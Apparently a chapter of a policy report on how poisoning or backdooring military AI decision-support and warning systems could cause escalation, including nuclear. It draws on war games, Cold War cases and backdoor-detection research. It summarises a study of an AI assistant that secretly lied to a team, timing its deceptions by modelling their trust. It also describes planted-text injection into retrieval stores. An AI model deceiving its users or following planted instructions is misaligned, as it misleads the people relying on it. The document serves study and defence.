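How much the victim should infer depends on how common such intrusions are among states that have no plans for war. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will attack, and then finds that the rival has tampered with its software. A rival that was about to attack would have done this nine times in ten. If a rival with no such plan would have done it six times in ten, because everyone does it, the discovery raises the estimate only to

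$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27 \text{ percent.}$$

If a peaceful rival would have done it only one time in ten, the estimate rises to about 69 percent. A government whose threshold for striking had fallen to 50 percent would wait in the first case and strike in the second.

States spy on each other's networks constantly, so a theft of model parameters is probably routine espionage. Tampering with a warning model looks more like preparation for an attack, since making a rival miscount tanks yields no intelligence. But nobody outside a few governments knows how often states tamper with models as a precaution, with no attack planned, and a victim that has never found such tampering before may wrongly conclude that it is rare.

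The rival's reaction can make matters worse. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether small initial fears can multiply when each side fears what the other fears. The state that planted the backdoor may learn that the victim has found it. Knowing that the victim now has more reason to strike, it puts its own forces on alert. To the victim, the alert looks like the start of the attack that the backdoor was meant to support. This can happen even if neither government wants a war. A victim that hides its discovery and quietly repairs the model avoids this cycle but gives up the chance to complain.

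### Why most cyber attacks have not escalated

The last two decades of hacking have produced fewer wars than this reasoning alone would lead us to expect. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, academic studies that used observational data, surveys and simulations found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. The usual explanation is that most such attacks do too little damage to matter. They are also secret and kill no one, so a government can ignore one without looking weak.

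People may even treat a cyber attack as milder than other attacks with the same results. In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment in which Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyber attack than for a comparable attack by other means. Strategists call this a means-based threshold because it depends on the type of weapon as well as the harm, while an effects-based threshold depends only on the harm. Kunertova cites the experiment as evidence that cyber attacks can restrain escalation and even calm a crisis.

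Other results point weakly in the same direction. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) summarises a survey experiment with 800 online respondents, in which players acting for a state chose to limit escalation about 43 percent of the time. The result seemed to depend on the kind of government involved. Erica Lonergan, a scholar of cyber conflict, wrote in an Atlantic Council discussion that practitioners and academics had long assumed cyber operations were dangerously escalatory, and that opinion had only recently begun to shift away from that view.

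These findings transfer poorly to attacks on decision systems, for two reasons. First, low damage reduces escalation only if the victim cares mainly about damage. A corrupted warning system does no visible harm until war comes, and leaders fear that future harm. Second, respondents in a survey about a hacked power plant can assume that their government still knows what is going on, which may not be true when its decision systems are attacked. A War on the Rocks article on cyber deterrence adds that low destructiveness makes cyber attacks seem less risky to launch as well as easier to absorb. If states think that corrupting a rival's AI is easy and safe, they will do it more often, including at dangerous moments.

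The second reason is that the cases come mostly from calm periods. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that since the end of the Cold War cyber operations have worked as a pressure-release valve by giving leaders a nonlethal way to respond, but that this effect depends on relations between the states and can change quickly. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that no two nuclear-armed peers have used cyber operations on each other during a militarised crisis, and finds no basis in the research for confidence that such operations would be harmless, let alone calming. The evidence puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a single intrusion to start a war in ordinary times, but it is a much weaker guide to what an intrusion would do when war is already close.

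### The Baltic workshop

The most direct recent challenge to the idea that AI makes conflicts more escalatory comes from the workshop behind Kunertova's study for the Atlantic Council. Policy experts and scholars considered a scenario in which an enemy sends a fast, lethal mass of AI-enabled drones into the Baltic region. They then ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed:

| Response | How participants treated it |
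|---|---|
| Diplomatic action, electronic warfare | First choices, often at the same time |
| Conventional strikes, cyber operations, directed-energy weapons such as lasers | Second group |
| Economic sanctions | A medium-term tool, too slow for an immediate response |
| A nuclear weapon designed for its electromagnetic pulse | Least likely and most escalatory; unacceptable over NATO territory |

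Kunertova concluded that escalation depends on the target, the physical damage and whether there are casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI. Participants thought enemy troops near a border were more escalatory than a swarm of AI-powered drones. The finding is plausible, and it agrees with other research she cites, in which players were less likely to escalate after losing a large drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

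But the workshop participants considered how NATO should answer an attack by AI-enabled weapons, not what it would do on discovering that someone had corrupted its own warning system. This difference matters for the threshold model because the drones in the scenario left the alliance's ability to understand events intact. The participants' own conclusion also leaves room for concern, because "the choice of target" covers an attack on command systems. If leaders judge by target, they would treat jamming a radar that guards a headquarters differently from jamming one that guards a supply depot.

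Participants placed cyber operations and conventional strikes together in the second group, which is surprising if cyber means are clearly milder than others. They ranked electronic warfare ahead of both. One reason may be that jamming is the obvious way to stop drones, so they were ranking usefulness as well as risk. Another may be that the effects of jamming stop when the transmitter does. If so, spoofing a sensor might cause less alarm than tampering with a model, although both could produce the same false picture.

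Kunertova thinks AI's speed and opacity increase the risk of inadvertent escalation. She recommends that NATO authorize commanders in advance to respond when time is short, so that the alliance isn't paralyzed. This would help against an attack that cuts off or slows the chain of command. But if an attack falsified what a local commander sees, the decision to respond would bypass the people best placed to notice that the picture doesn't fit with other reports.

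### Doubt as a brake

A government that distrusts its software might become more careful. Horowitz gives this argument more weight than most writers on AI and nuclear risk do. He thinks armed forces usually want equipment that works and leaders want to keep their options open, so awareness of the risks could lead to more human checking. In his view, many other writers assume that states will behave foolishly, for example by automating a warning system they can't properly test.

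Horowitz expects trust in a technology to change as it matures. In an early "hype period", people overrate a system and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it less than it deserves. Users know when to overrule it only once their confidence matches its performance. An attack is most likely to mislead during the hype period, because users are checking less. If the victim discovers the attack, the shock may end the hype period early and lead the armed force to treat its software more sensibly.

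Caution of this kind can help on the deliberate pathway, where leaders know about the compromise and must decide what to do, but not on the inadvertent one, where they act on false information that they believe. Even a government that has discovered a compromise may be cautious about its software without being cautious about its enemy. Leaders who can't trust their warning system have a reason to delay their own attack, but also a reason to fear that an enemy attack could arrive undetected.

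War games offer some evidence on how uncertainty about AI affects decisions, though the players were uncertain about their rival's AI, not their own. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, by Jensen, Atalan and Macias, reports the results. The players led Green, a nuclear-armed state whose small ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew only that Purple had AI, not how good it was or how Purple used it. The scenario was otherwise the same for both groups. Over three rounds, Purple moved from pressure to limited strikes and then to mass conventional attacks.

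In most respects, there was no statistically significant difference between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not. Both groups responded to the opening crisis with similar force, preferred similar targets and gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, which counts against the view that AI is escalatory in itself. They differed in the last round, after Purple's mass strikes. The informed players ordered limited strikes and tried to preserve a way out of the conflict, while the uninformed players chose harsher conventional attacks, hoping that a heavy blow would end the fighting.

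The result complicates Kunertova's advice that NATO should make its sensitive AI opaque to opponents, because an opponent who can't understand NATO's systems may hit harder. It also suggests a risk in corrupting a rival's software. The attacker may have had a fair idea of how the rival's AI behaved before the attack, but nobody can predict exactly how a poisoned model will respond to a new situation. The attacker therefore knows less afterwards, which puts it closer to the position of the uninformed group.

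The players also had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. Those who knew about Purple's AI favoured attacking data processing and decision-making, and talked about spoofing the software that advised Purple's leaders to slow the crisis. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment that civilians need. The uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons because they couldn't tell what an attack on decision-making would achieve. Some of them warned against cutting communications, because a bad algorithm without fresh data would give even worse advice.

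The games could not test whether confusing the enemy's advisers would slow a crisis, because the organisers had fixed Purple's moves in advance so that it escalated whatever the players did. A real opponent might have paused or panicked. The games also had only 29 players, most of them presumably American, which is too few to detect anything but large differences. The lack of a significant effect in the early rounds is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

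### Advisers that lie

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which players in a simulated military crisis receive secretly corrupted AI advice. The closest studies test either people with a hostile adviser outside a crisis, or AI models in a simulated crisis without a hostile adviser.

In *Learning to Lie* (2025), Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues had 75 university students play 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three. In each round, the students answered separately, saw an AI assistant's answer, and then discussed how to divide points among themselves and the assistant based on whose answers they trusted. The team scored the points it gave to correct answers. For ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. For the other fifteen, it secretly tried to harm the team, using a model of how the students' trust rose and fell to decide when to lie. When it lied, it backed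 the wrong answer of the student who had been most accurate so far, to make the error seem well supported.

The assistant lowered the teams' scores, and the students gave it fewer points as its mistakes accumulated. They seemed to lose trust in it faster than in each other. The researchers suggest that the students may have started with high expectations from using chatbots, or that one mistake on an easy question badly damaged the assistant's credibility. An attacker would therefore do best to lie rarely and otherwise give useful answers, and the assistant had learned to balance the two.

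Intelligence staff would lose trust in a hostile adviser more slowly than the students did. The game revealed the correct answer after every round, whereas an officer who accepts a false estimate of an enemy's intentions may not find out for months. Staff also have advantages over the students, because they can consult other sources and some of them know that enemies plant false information. The experiment supports the first step of the inadvertent pathway, that a hostile adviser can mislead a group. It did not test whether a misled group would escalate, because nothing in a trivia game resembles the fear of being attacked.

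Language models can change their advice substantially in response to small changes in what they read. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had copies of a small open model play eight countries in a 14-day simulated crisis. Each action earned an escalation score, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, of about 1,800 words, the average score per country was 6.37. When the researchers added a request of fewer than 50 words, asking the model to think privately about how to reduce tension before it acted, the average fell 57 percent to 2.76 and no country used nuclear weapons. A similar request to balance objectives against risks cut the score by 28 percent, while a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent. Making the model's output less random also reduced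 the score, by up to 48 percent.

Elbaum and Panter see a model's sensitivity to instructions as good news, because users without technical training can make it less aggressive. That sensitivity is a weakness if an opponent can add instructions too. A hidden instruction to assume the worst about the enemy, planted in a document that the software retrieves, might make its advice more aggressive. They did not test this, and text in a document may affect a model less than its user's instructions do. The model they tested was also small, with little safety training, and they chose it because they expected it to escalate easily, so stronger models may be steadier.

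More recent games suggest that the goal a model is given matters as much as its general tendency to escalate. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested leading models in simulated nuclear crises, including one built around fear of a first strike, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the simulations. League and Dawson expected the same result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The players avoided war in the first game, and again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons in a third game after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

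League and Dawson ran only a few games and changed more than one thing compared with Payne, such as letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered. If the goal mattered, an opponent could make a model's advice more dangerous by altering the sentence that tells it what its side wants, without corrupting its information about the battlefield. An officer who checked every fact in the resulting plan might find no errors.

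## What changes when the target is nuclear warning or command?

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and let them order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. An opponent can corrupt its data with the same methods that work on a target list, but the victim has far less time to catch the error and may be unable to undo it.

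An officer who doubts an entry on a target list can often wait for another satellite pass. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour. Detecting and confirming the launch takes up part of that time, so a president might have ten minutes to decide whether to respond with ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled. The Pershing II missiles that the United States moved to West Germany in 1983 could reach Soviet soil in under ten minutes, according to the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?*, so Soviet leaders would have had almost no time to decide.

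Nuclear forces must also always work on a legitimate order and never work without one, a pair of demands that the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* calls "always-never". A false alarm threatens the "never" and a suppressed alarm threatens the "always". Protecting against one tends to expose a state to the other, since weapons kept ready for immediate launch are easier to launch by mistake.

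AI could detect launches faster, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train it on simulations because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. False alarms would also be hard to avoid because attacks are so rare. A model that checked the sky once a minute and raised a false alarm only once in a million checks would still raise one about every two years, and every alarm so far would have been false.

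In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported five incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly have consisted of so few. Horowitz worries that armed forces that trust AI might remove officers like Petrov from this role, or that a future Petrov might defer to the machine. An attacker who knew which signs such an officer looked for could also try to fake them.

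Few governments would want to make an opponent's warning system show a false nuclear attack from their own country, since they would risk a real one in return. A third party might do so in the hope of setting two enemies against each other. But a state is more likely to tamper with a warning system to blind it before an attack, or to gain an advantage in a conventional war in which the opponent relies on the same equipment.

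### Equipment with two jobs

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) focuses on satellites, radars and communications that serve both. An early-warning satellite detects the heat of a missile's engine whether the warhead is nuclear or conventional. An enemy therefore has a reason to blind the satellite to help its conventional missiles get through, but doing so also stops the victim from seeing nuclear launches.

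Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attack" for one that damages a nuclear system as a side effect. The American radar at Fylingdales in England already helps defend against conventional missiles, and Acton expected more radars to take on that role as conventional missiles gained range. The United States had also cut spare capacity in its nuclear command system after the Cold War to save money, so each loss would matter more.

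*Escalation through Entanglement* distinguishes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- Crisis instability: the victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim takes a move in the conventional war for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- The damage-limitation window: the victim fears losing the means to reduce the harm a nuclear war would do to it, such as missile defences that depend on the radars, and acts while it still has them.

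Acton wrote mainly about missiles, anti-satellite weapons and hacking, but his reasoning also applies to AI. Suppose the army in the invented border case has nuclear weapons, and uses its vehicle counter to watch the neighbour's mobile missile launchers as well as its tanks. The neighbour planted its backdoor to hide tanks. When the army discovers that vehicles with a certain mark are counted as trucks, it has to consider whether missile launchers with the same mark have left their garrisons unnoticed. The neighbour may never have thought of hiding launchers this way, but the army has no quick way to find out.

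Acton also warned that a victim could mistake spying on dual-use warning systems for an attack. The danger depends on when the victim plans to retaliate. A government that intends to absorb a nuclear attack first can tolerate briefly losing early warning better than one that intends to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air. Acton thought China was considering moving towards the second posture, at least during crises.

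Entanglement might also make an attacker hesitate, but only if the attacker knows the equipment is shared and believes the victim would panic. The easiest remedy Acton proposes is therefore to make officers aware of the problem, so that they consider it when choosing targets and interpreting attacks on their own side. The debate on the subject had been almost entirely American, according to a Carnegie Endowment report that included work by Russian and Chinese teams.

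### RYAN

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model to calculate the danger of nuclear attack. Its name came from the Russian words for "surprise nuclear missile attack". A partly declassified 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advised the White House on intelligence, describes the system. The model held about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, chosen because Soviet experts thought such factors had decided the Second World War. About 200 staff kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret economic figures.

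The model scored Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and comfortable at 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. According to a passage whose source remains secret, the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks of falling below 40. PFIAB found no evidence that the Politburo, the ruling committee, had made any such plan, and could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. PFIAB suspected that a scientific-looking number appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers.

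The model's main weakness was its assumption that a large American lead in relative strength meant an attack might be coming. Anything that made the United States look stronger therefore moved the reading closer to the danger line. American intelligence may have unintentionally added to the alarm. PFIAB quotes the FBI as noting that, in some double-agent operations, American agencies had passed the Soviets material that could be read as implying plans for a pre-emptive attack. Nobody has shown that this material entered the model. But a state that exaggerates its weapons to deter an opponent could push any software built on the same assumption closer to warning of an attack.

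Alongside the model, the KGB ran RYAN, a worldwide watch for signs of attack that it announced internally in May 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, examines RYAN through the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. RYAN's catalogue grew to 292 indicators, including activity in the White House car park. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more.

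The files contain no sign that agents' reports entered the 40,000-item model, so they don't show that the agents' fears reached the Politburo through the computer. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the indicators or given them numerical weights. The files also mention software problems that apparently went unsolved.

Historians disagree about how dangerous all this was. Fischer (1997) judged the Soviet fears genuine in *A Cold War Conundrum*, but later, writing about the Stasi files, admitted to having been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of the KGB's cables and by Gordievsky's accounts. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said privately in May 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Some writers treat NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, which rehearsed nuclear release procedures,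 as a near miss. The historian Simon Miles objects that the Warsaw Pact alert usually cited as proof began and ended before the exercise did.

RYAN is therefore good evidence that a warning organisation can go on collecting biased information for years, but much weaker evidence that this nearly caused a war. Some of the people running it were sceptical. In August 1984 a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that they had to avoid being deceived by their own indicators, and Wolf urged constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis. Sceptics could dispute these indicators because they were in a written list, and it would be much harder to dispute the weights of a trained model.

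American analysts concluded in 1984 that the Soviet alarm was mostly propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought they were overconfident and warned that wrongly dismissing the fear could have led the United States into provocative exercises. A state that corrupts a rival's warning data may also be slow to notice the fear it has caused.

### Canopy Wing

Wolf's service also learned of an American plan to attack Soviet command directly. James Hall, a US Army signals specialist, sold secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1980s, including a document on a programme called Canopy Wing. In a 1997 memoir, Wolf described it as a list of the kinds of electronic warfare the United States would use to neutralise Soviet-bloc command centres in an all-out war. The document included a precise method of cutting off the high-frequency radio the Soviet high command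 used to give orders. East Germany passed the document to Moscow, which installed scramblers and other countermeasures.

Most of what outsiders know about Canopy Wing comes from Wolf and other former East German officers, who had reason to present their work as important. It isn't clear how far the programme had progressed or whether it would have worked. But their account illustrates how secretly disabling an opponent's command system in a nuclear crisis can make war more likely, a problem that Gartzke and Lindsay examine in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016).

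Suppose two nuclear states are in a dispute, and each expects the other to give way. One has planted software that will probably stop the other's missiles from launching, so it has less to fear and stands firm. Its opponent, unaware of the software, believes its missiles will work and also stands firm. If the opponent knew, it might back down, but it might equally repair the flaw, as Moscow did, so the attacker has a strong reason to keep quiet. The danger here comes from the victim not knowing about the attack, whereas much of the worry about attacks on ordinary decision systems concerns what happens when the victim finds out.

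### Teams with a way into nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* used war games to test how such access affects the people who have it. Schneider and colleagues had 115 teams, usually of four to six players, act as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering nuclear use.

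The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that had a high probability of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told other teams, in nearly identical words, that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. The rest had both the weapon and the vulnerability, or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
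|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| Weapon and vulnerability | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | None |

Vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first, although much of the literature had predicted that they would. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious, some because they doubted that their own weapons would work. This fits the threshold arithmetic, in which a compromise that weakens a state's ability to attack gives it less reason to strike first.

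In the second scenario, 82 percent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 percent of those that also had the vulnerability. More than 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that planned campaigns against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 20 relied on the cyber weapon, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only 4 planned to attack without it. Players often described it as covert and less escalatory than other options. The briefing used equally uncertain language about the weapon and the vulnerability, but players trusted the weapon more.

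The vulnerability also led some teams to give lower commanders authority to launch, or to automate retaliation, a slower effect that may be as worrying. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on their command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. Under such an order, an ordinary malfunction mistaken for hacking could start a nuclear war.

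Each group had roughly 30 teams, so 21 percent is about six teams. Only about one player in six had nuclear expertise, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. The researchers deliberately made the weapon stronger than a real one would probably be. The game also tested the loss of the ability to launch, not corrupted warning. Every team learned of its vulnerability from a briefing it could trust, and none had to decide whether an alarm was real.

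In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger of attacking a network depends on its structure. Concentrating information in a few central nodes makes a network efficient but can give an opponent a reason to escalate deliberately. Complexity and entanglement raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Attacks that exploit trust in data carry the greatest risk. The earlier study had recommended spreading command over many routes, partly to make an attacker less confident of disabling it.

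### Subverted advisers and useful fog

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, describes workshops where nuclear and AI specialists discussed, among other topics, an AI adviser that helps leaders decide whether and how to escalate. Some participants, whom Geist and Lohn called "subversionists", thought the main danger was that opponents would manipulate such systems. Even without authority to launch weapons, an adviser could do great harm if leaders relied on it and an enemy had shaped its advice. Geist and Lohn also worried that governments would adopt these advisers before the technology was ready, and that a rival might overestimate what the advisers could do.

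They allowed that AI might also help by giving leaders better information. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes a literature that began with warnings and now covers benefits as well. It lists adversary action against AI among the sources of nuclear risk, but also suggests that AI could give leaders more time to decide.

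Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that deception can steady deterrence. Many strategists fear that AI will make it possible to find every missile launcher and submarine, so that a first strike could disarm an opponent. Geist replies that the hider can use AI as well, and that deception may create uncertainty faster than better sensors can reduce it. A government that can't be sure of destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons has little reason to attack them.

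Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and its enemy has 200 warheads to use against them. If the enemy's software finds every launcher, the enemy can aim two warheads at each and destroy nearly all of them. If the state adds 300 decoys that the software can't tell from real launchers, the enemy can hit only half of the 400 objects. About 50 launchers would then survive, far more than it would take to deter most governments.

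But deception discourages a disarming strike only if the rival knows it might be fooled. If the rival's software picks out 100 objects, mostly decoys, and reports high confidence in each, the rival may believe that a disarming strike would work and launch one that fails. The war-game players' faith in their cyber weapon suggests that leaders may not doubt such software on their own. Geist's argument best supports concealing one's own retaliatory forces in ways the rival knows are possible. It gives little support to secretly corrupting the rival's model, and none to corrupting the sensors the rival uses to judge whether it is under attack.

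Concealment could also discourage states from integrating AI into nuclear operations in dangerous ways. Horowitz argues that states are less likely to do so the more confident they are that their forces could survive a first strike. A government that trusts its decoys and hidden launchers can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real.

### What governments have disclosed

No government has publicly said that it lets a machine-learning model decide whether a nuclear attack is under way. Armed forces have automated parts of their nuclear systems since the 1960s, using rules that engineers wrote by hand. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system was the most automated. If it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

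The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. His remark implies that AI will have some role, though he did not say publicly which models would handle warning data.

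These commitments protect against a machine that launches by itself. They do much less against corrupted data, because an officer who believes false information on a screen still counts as a human in the loop. The American wording is the broadest because it covers the information that reaches the president, but it does not require that the person in the loop have an independent way to check that information.

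AI can influence a nuclear decision even if it is not part of the warning network. In a crisis, leaders would judge an alarm partly by what they already believed about the enemy's intentions, and software may have written the intelligence summaries behind that belief. The Chinese military has sought open-source strategic software that would do much of what RYAN's officers did by hand. An opponent could mislead such software without tampering with a radar or satellite.

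## Can the victim tell an attack from a malfunction, and name the attacker?

How a government responds to a failure in its decision software depends on what it thinks happened. It has to notice the failure, work out whether someone caused it deliberately, and identify the attacker. In an ordinary cyber attack, the last step is usually the hardest. When malicious code shuts down a power station, for example, the outage is obvious and the code shows that it was deliberate, but investigators still have to link the code to a person or a state. With an AI decision-support system, the investigation can fail much earlier.

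In the invented border case, the army might not learn that its vehicle counter had missed ninety tanks until a patrol drove past them. Its engineers would then know that the model had counted tanks as trucks, but not why. The neighbour may have planted a backdoor, but its crews may just have repainted their tanks, a replacement camera may produce slightly different images, or the contractor's staff may have labelled some pictures carelessly.

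### Faults without an enemy

Military software makes deadly errors even without enemy interference. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. British investigators found that several ordinary weaknesses contributed to the error, including overly broad rules for recognising such missiles and a probable failure of the aircraft's identification signal. An enemy attack that spoofed the radar could have looked much the same.

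Kunertova warns that as military AI grows more complex, it can produce "normal accidents", which are hard to distinguish from foreign interference. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that small faults in complicated, tightly linked systems combine in ways nobody foresees, so serious accidents are bound to happen. A platform that merges dozens of data feeds and several models is such a system. An investigator who finds three small faults that together explain a bad target list may not go on to look for an attacker.

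### Searching the model for a backdoor

The engineers could examine the vehicle counter itself. Ordinary tests can miss a dormant backdoor, so researchers have built several scanners to look for one. Nearly all of these scanners are for language models, and their results vary widely.

One of the better backdoor scanners is Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack. It lets a suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that the model will repeat scraps of the poisoned examples it memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of clearing all 13.

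The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried free generation on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The researchers could make this faint trace stand out by scoring the sample against a second model.

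Investigators who can only question a model have an even harder time. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two ways of doing this on six models. The better one, which feeds a model's answers back to it as new questions, found a trigger in about 2 percent of tries on average and found none in one of the models. If the tries were independent, a hundred at that average rate would find a trigger about 89 percent of the time, but would also raise at least one false alarm on about 16 percent of clean models.

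False alarms matter as much as misses. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. As first published, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because engineers had trained those two with smaller adjustments than usual. A corrected version flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. The original false-alarm rate had been measured on models trained with a single recipe, and a defence contractor's recipe would probably differ again. A scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models it examined, but also rated all five clean ones "suspicious". A scanner that cannot clear any model is of little use to a commander deciding whether to keep using a system in a crisis.

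### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Even a fairly good test gives an answer that depends on how many attacks the victim expects. Suppose an army investigates 100 ordinary faults in its decision software each year, and opponents attack the software twice. A test catches 80 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 10 percent of ordinary faults. In an average year it flags 1.6 attacks and 10 faults, so the chance that a flagged incident is an attack is

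$$\frac{2 \times 0.8}{2 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.1} = \frac{1.6}{11.6} \approx 14 \text{ percent.}$$

Six flags in seven are false, although the test sounds accurate, because ordinary faults are so much more common than attacks.

Now a crisis begins, and the army expects attacks at a rate of 20 a year. The same flag on the same kind of fault now means

$$\frac{20 \times 0.8}{20 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.1} = \frac{16}{26} \approx 62 \text{ percent.}$$

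If relations with a neighbouring country worsen between spring and autumn, an incident that the army would have treated as a probable glitch in spring becomes a probable attack in autumn, even though its engineers have found nothing new.

Raising the estimate is reasonable, since opponents presumably attack more often in a crisis. But the figure of 20 is a guess about the neighbour's behaviour, and the army may overlook changes in its own behaviour. In a crisis, staff use the software more heavily and in conditions new to it, so ordinary faults increase too.

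| Attacks the army expects in a year | Ordinary faults in a year | Chance that a flagged incident is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 14 percent |
| 12 | 100 | 49 percent |
| 20 | 100 | 62 percent |
| 20 | 300 | 35 percent |

Poor record-keeping can raise suspicion even without a crisis. An army that records every flagged incident as an attack will count about 12 attacks in a quiet year when only two took place. If it then expects 12 the following year, it will put the chance that a flagged incident is an attack at 49 percent instead of 14, though the actual threat has not changed.

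In February 1998, intruders broke into hundreds of US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. American officials suspected Iraq because of the timing and because some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The technical evidence was thin, and the intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

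Better testing can counter this. If the test wrongly flagged only 1 percent of ordinary faults, a flag in calm times would mean a 62 percent chance of an attack. Cutting false alarms tenfold thus adds as much confidence as expecting ten times as many attacks. Requiring two tests to agree would also help. If both had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, two flags in calm times would mean a 56 percent chance of an attack. But two scanners that compare a suspect model with the same few clean models are unlikely to be independent, so a photograph of the valley would be a better second test than another scanner.

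### Tracing planted text

When a language model answers from a store of documents, investigators have more evidence, because the planted text is usually still in the store. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) traces that text using attention weights, numbers that indicate how strongly each piece of the input influenced the answer. For each passage, the software averages only the few largest weights, since most of the rest is noise. It repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, because several planted texts that push the same answer divide the model's attention and make each one look less important.

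In one test, researchers planted five false texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 5.2 million, and the model read 50 passages per question. Of the five passages AttnTrace ranked as most responsible for each answer, 95 percent were planted. An earlier method reached 80 percent and took more than 100 seconds per answer, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace. Investigators need the exact text the model read, the wrong answer and the model's attention weights. A commercial supplier may not provide the weights, but investigators can use an open model instead.

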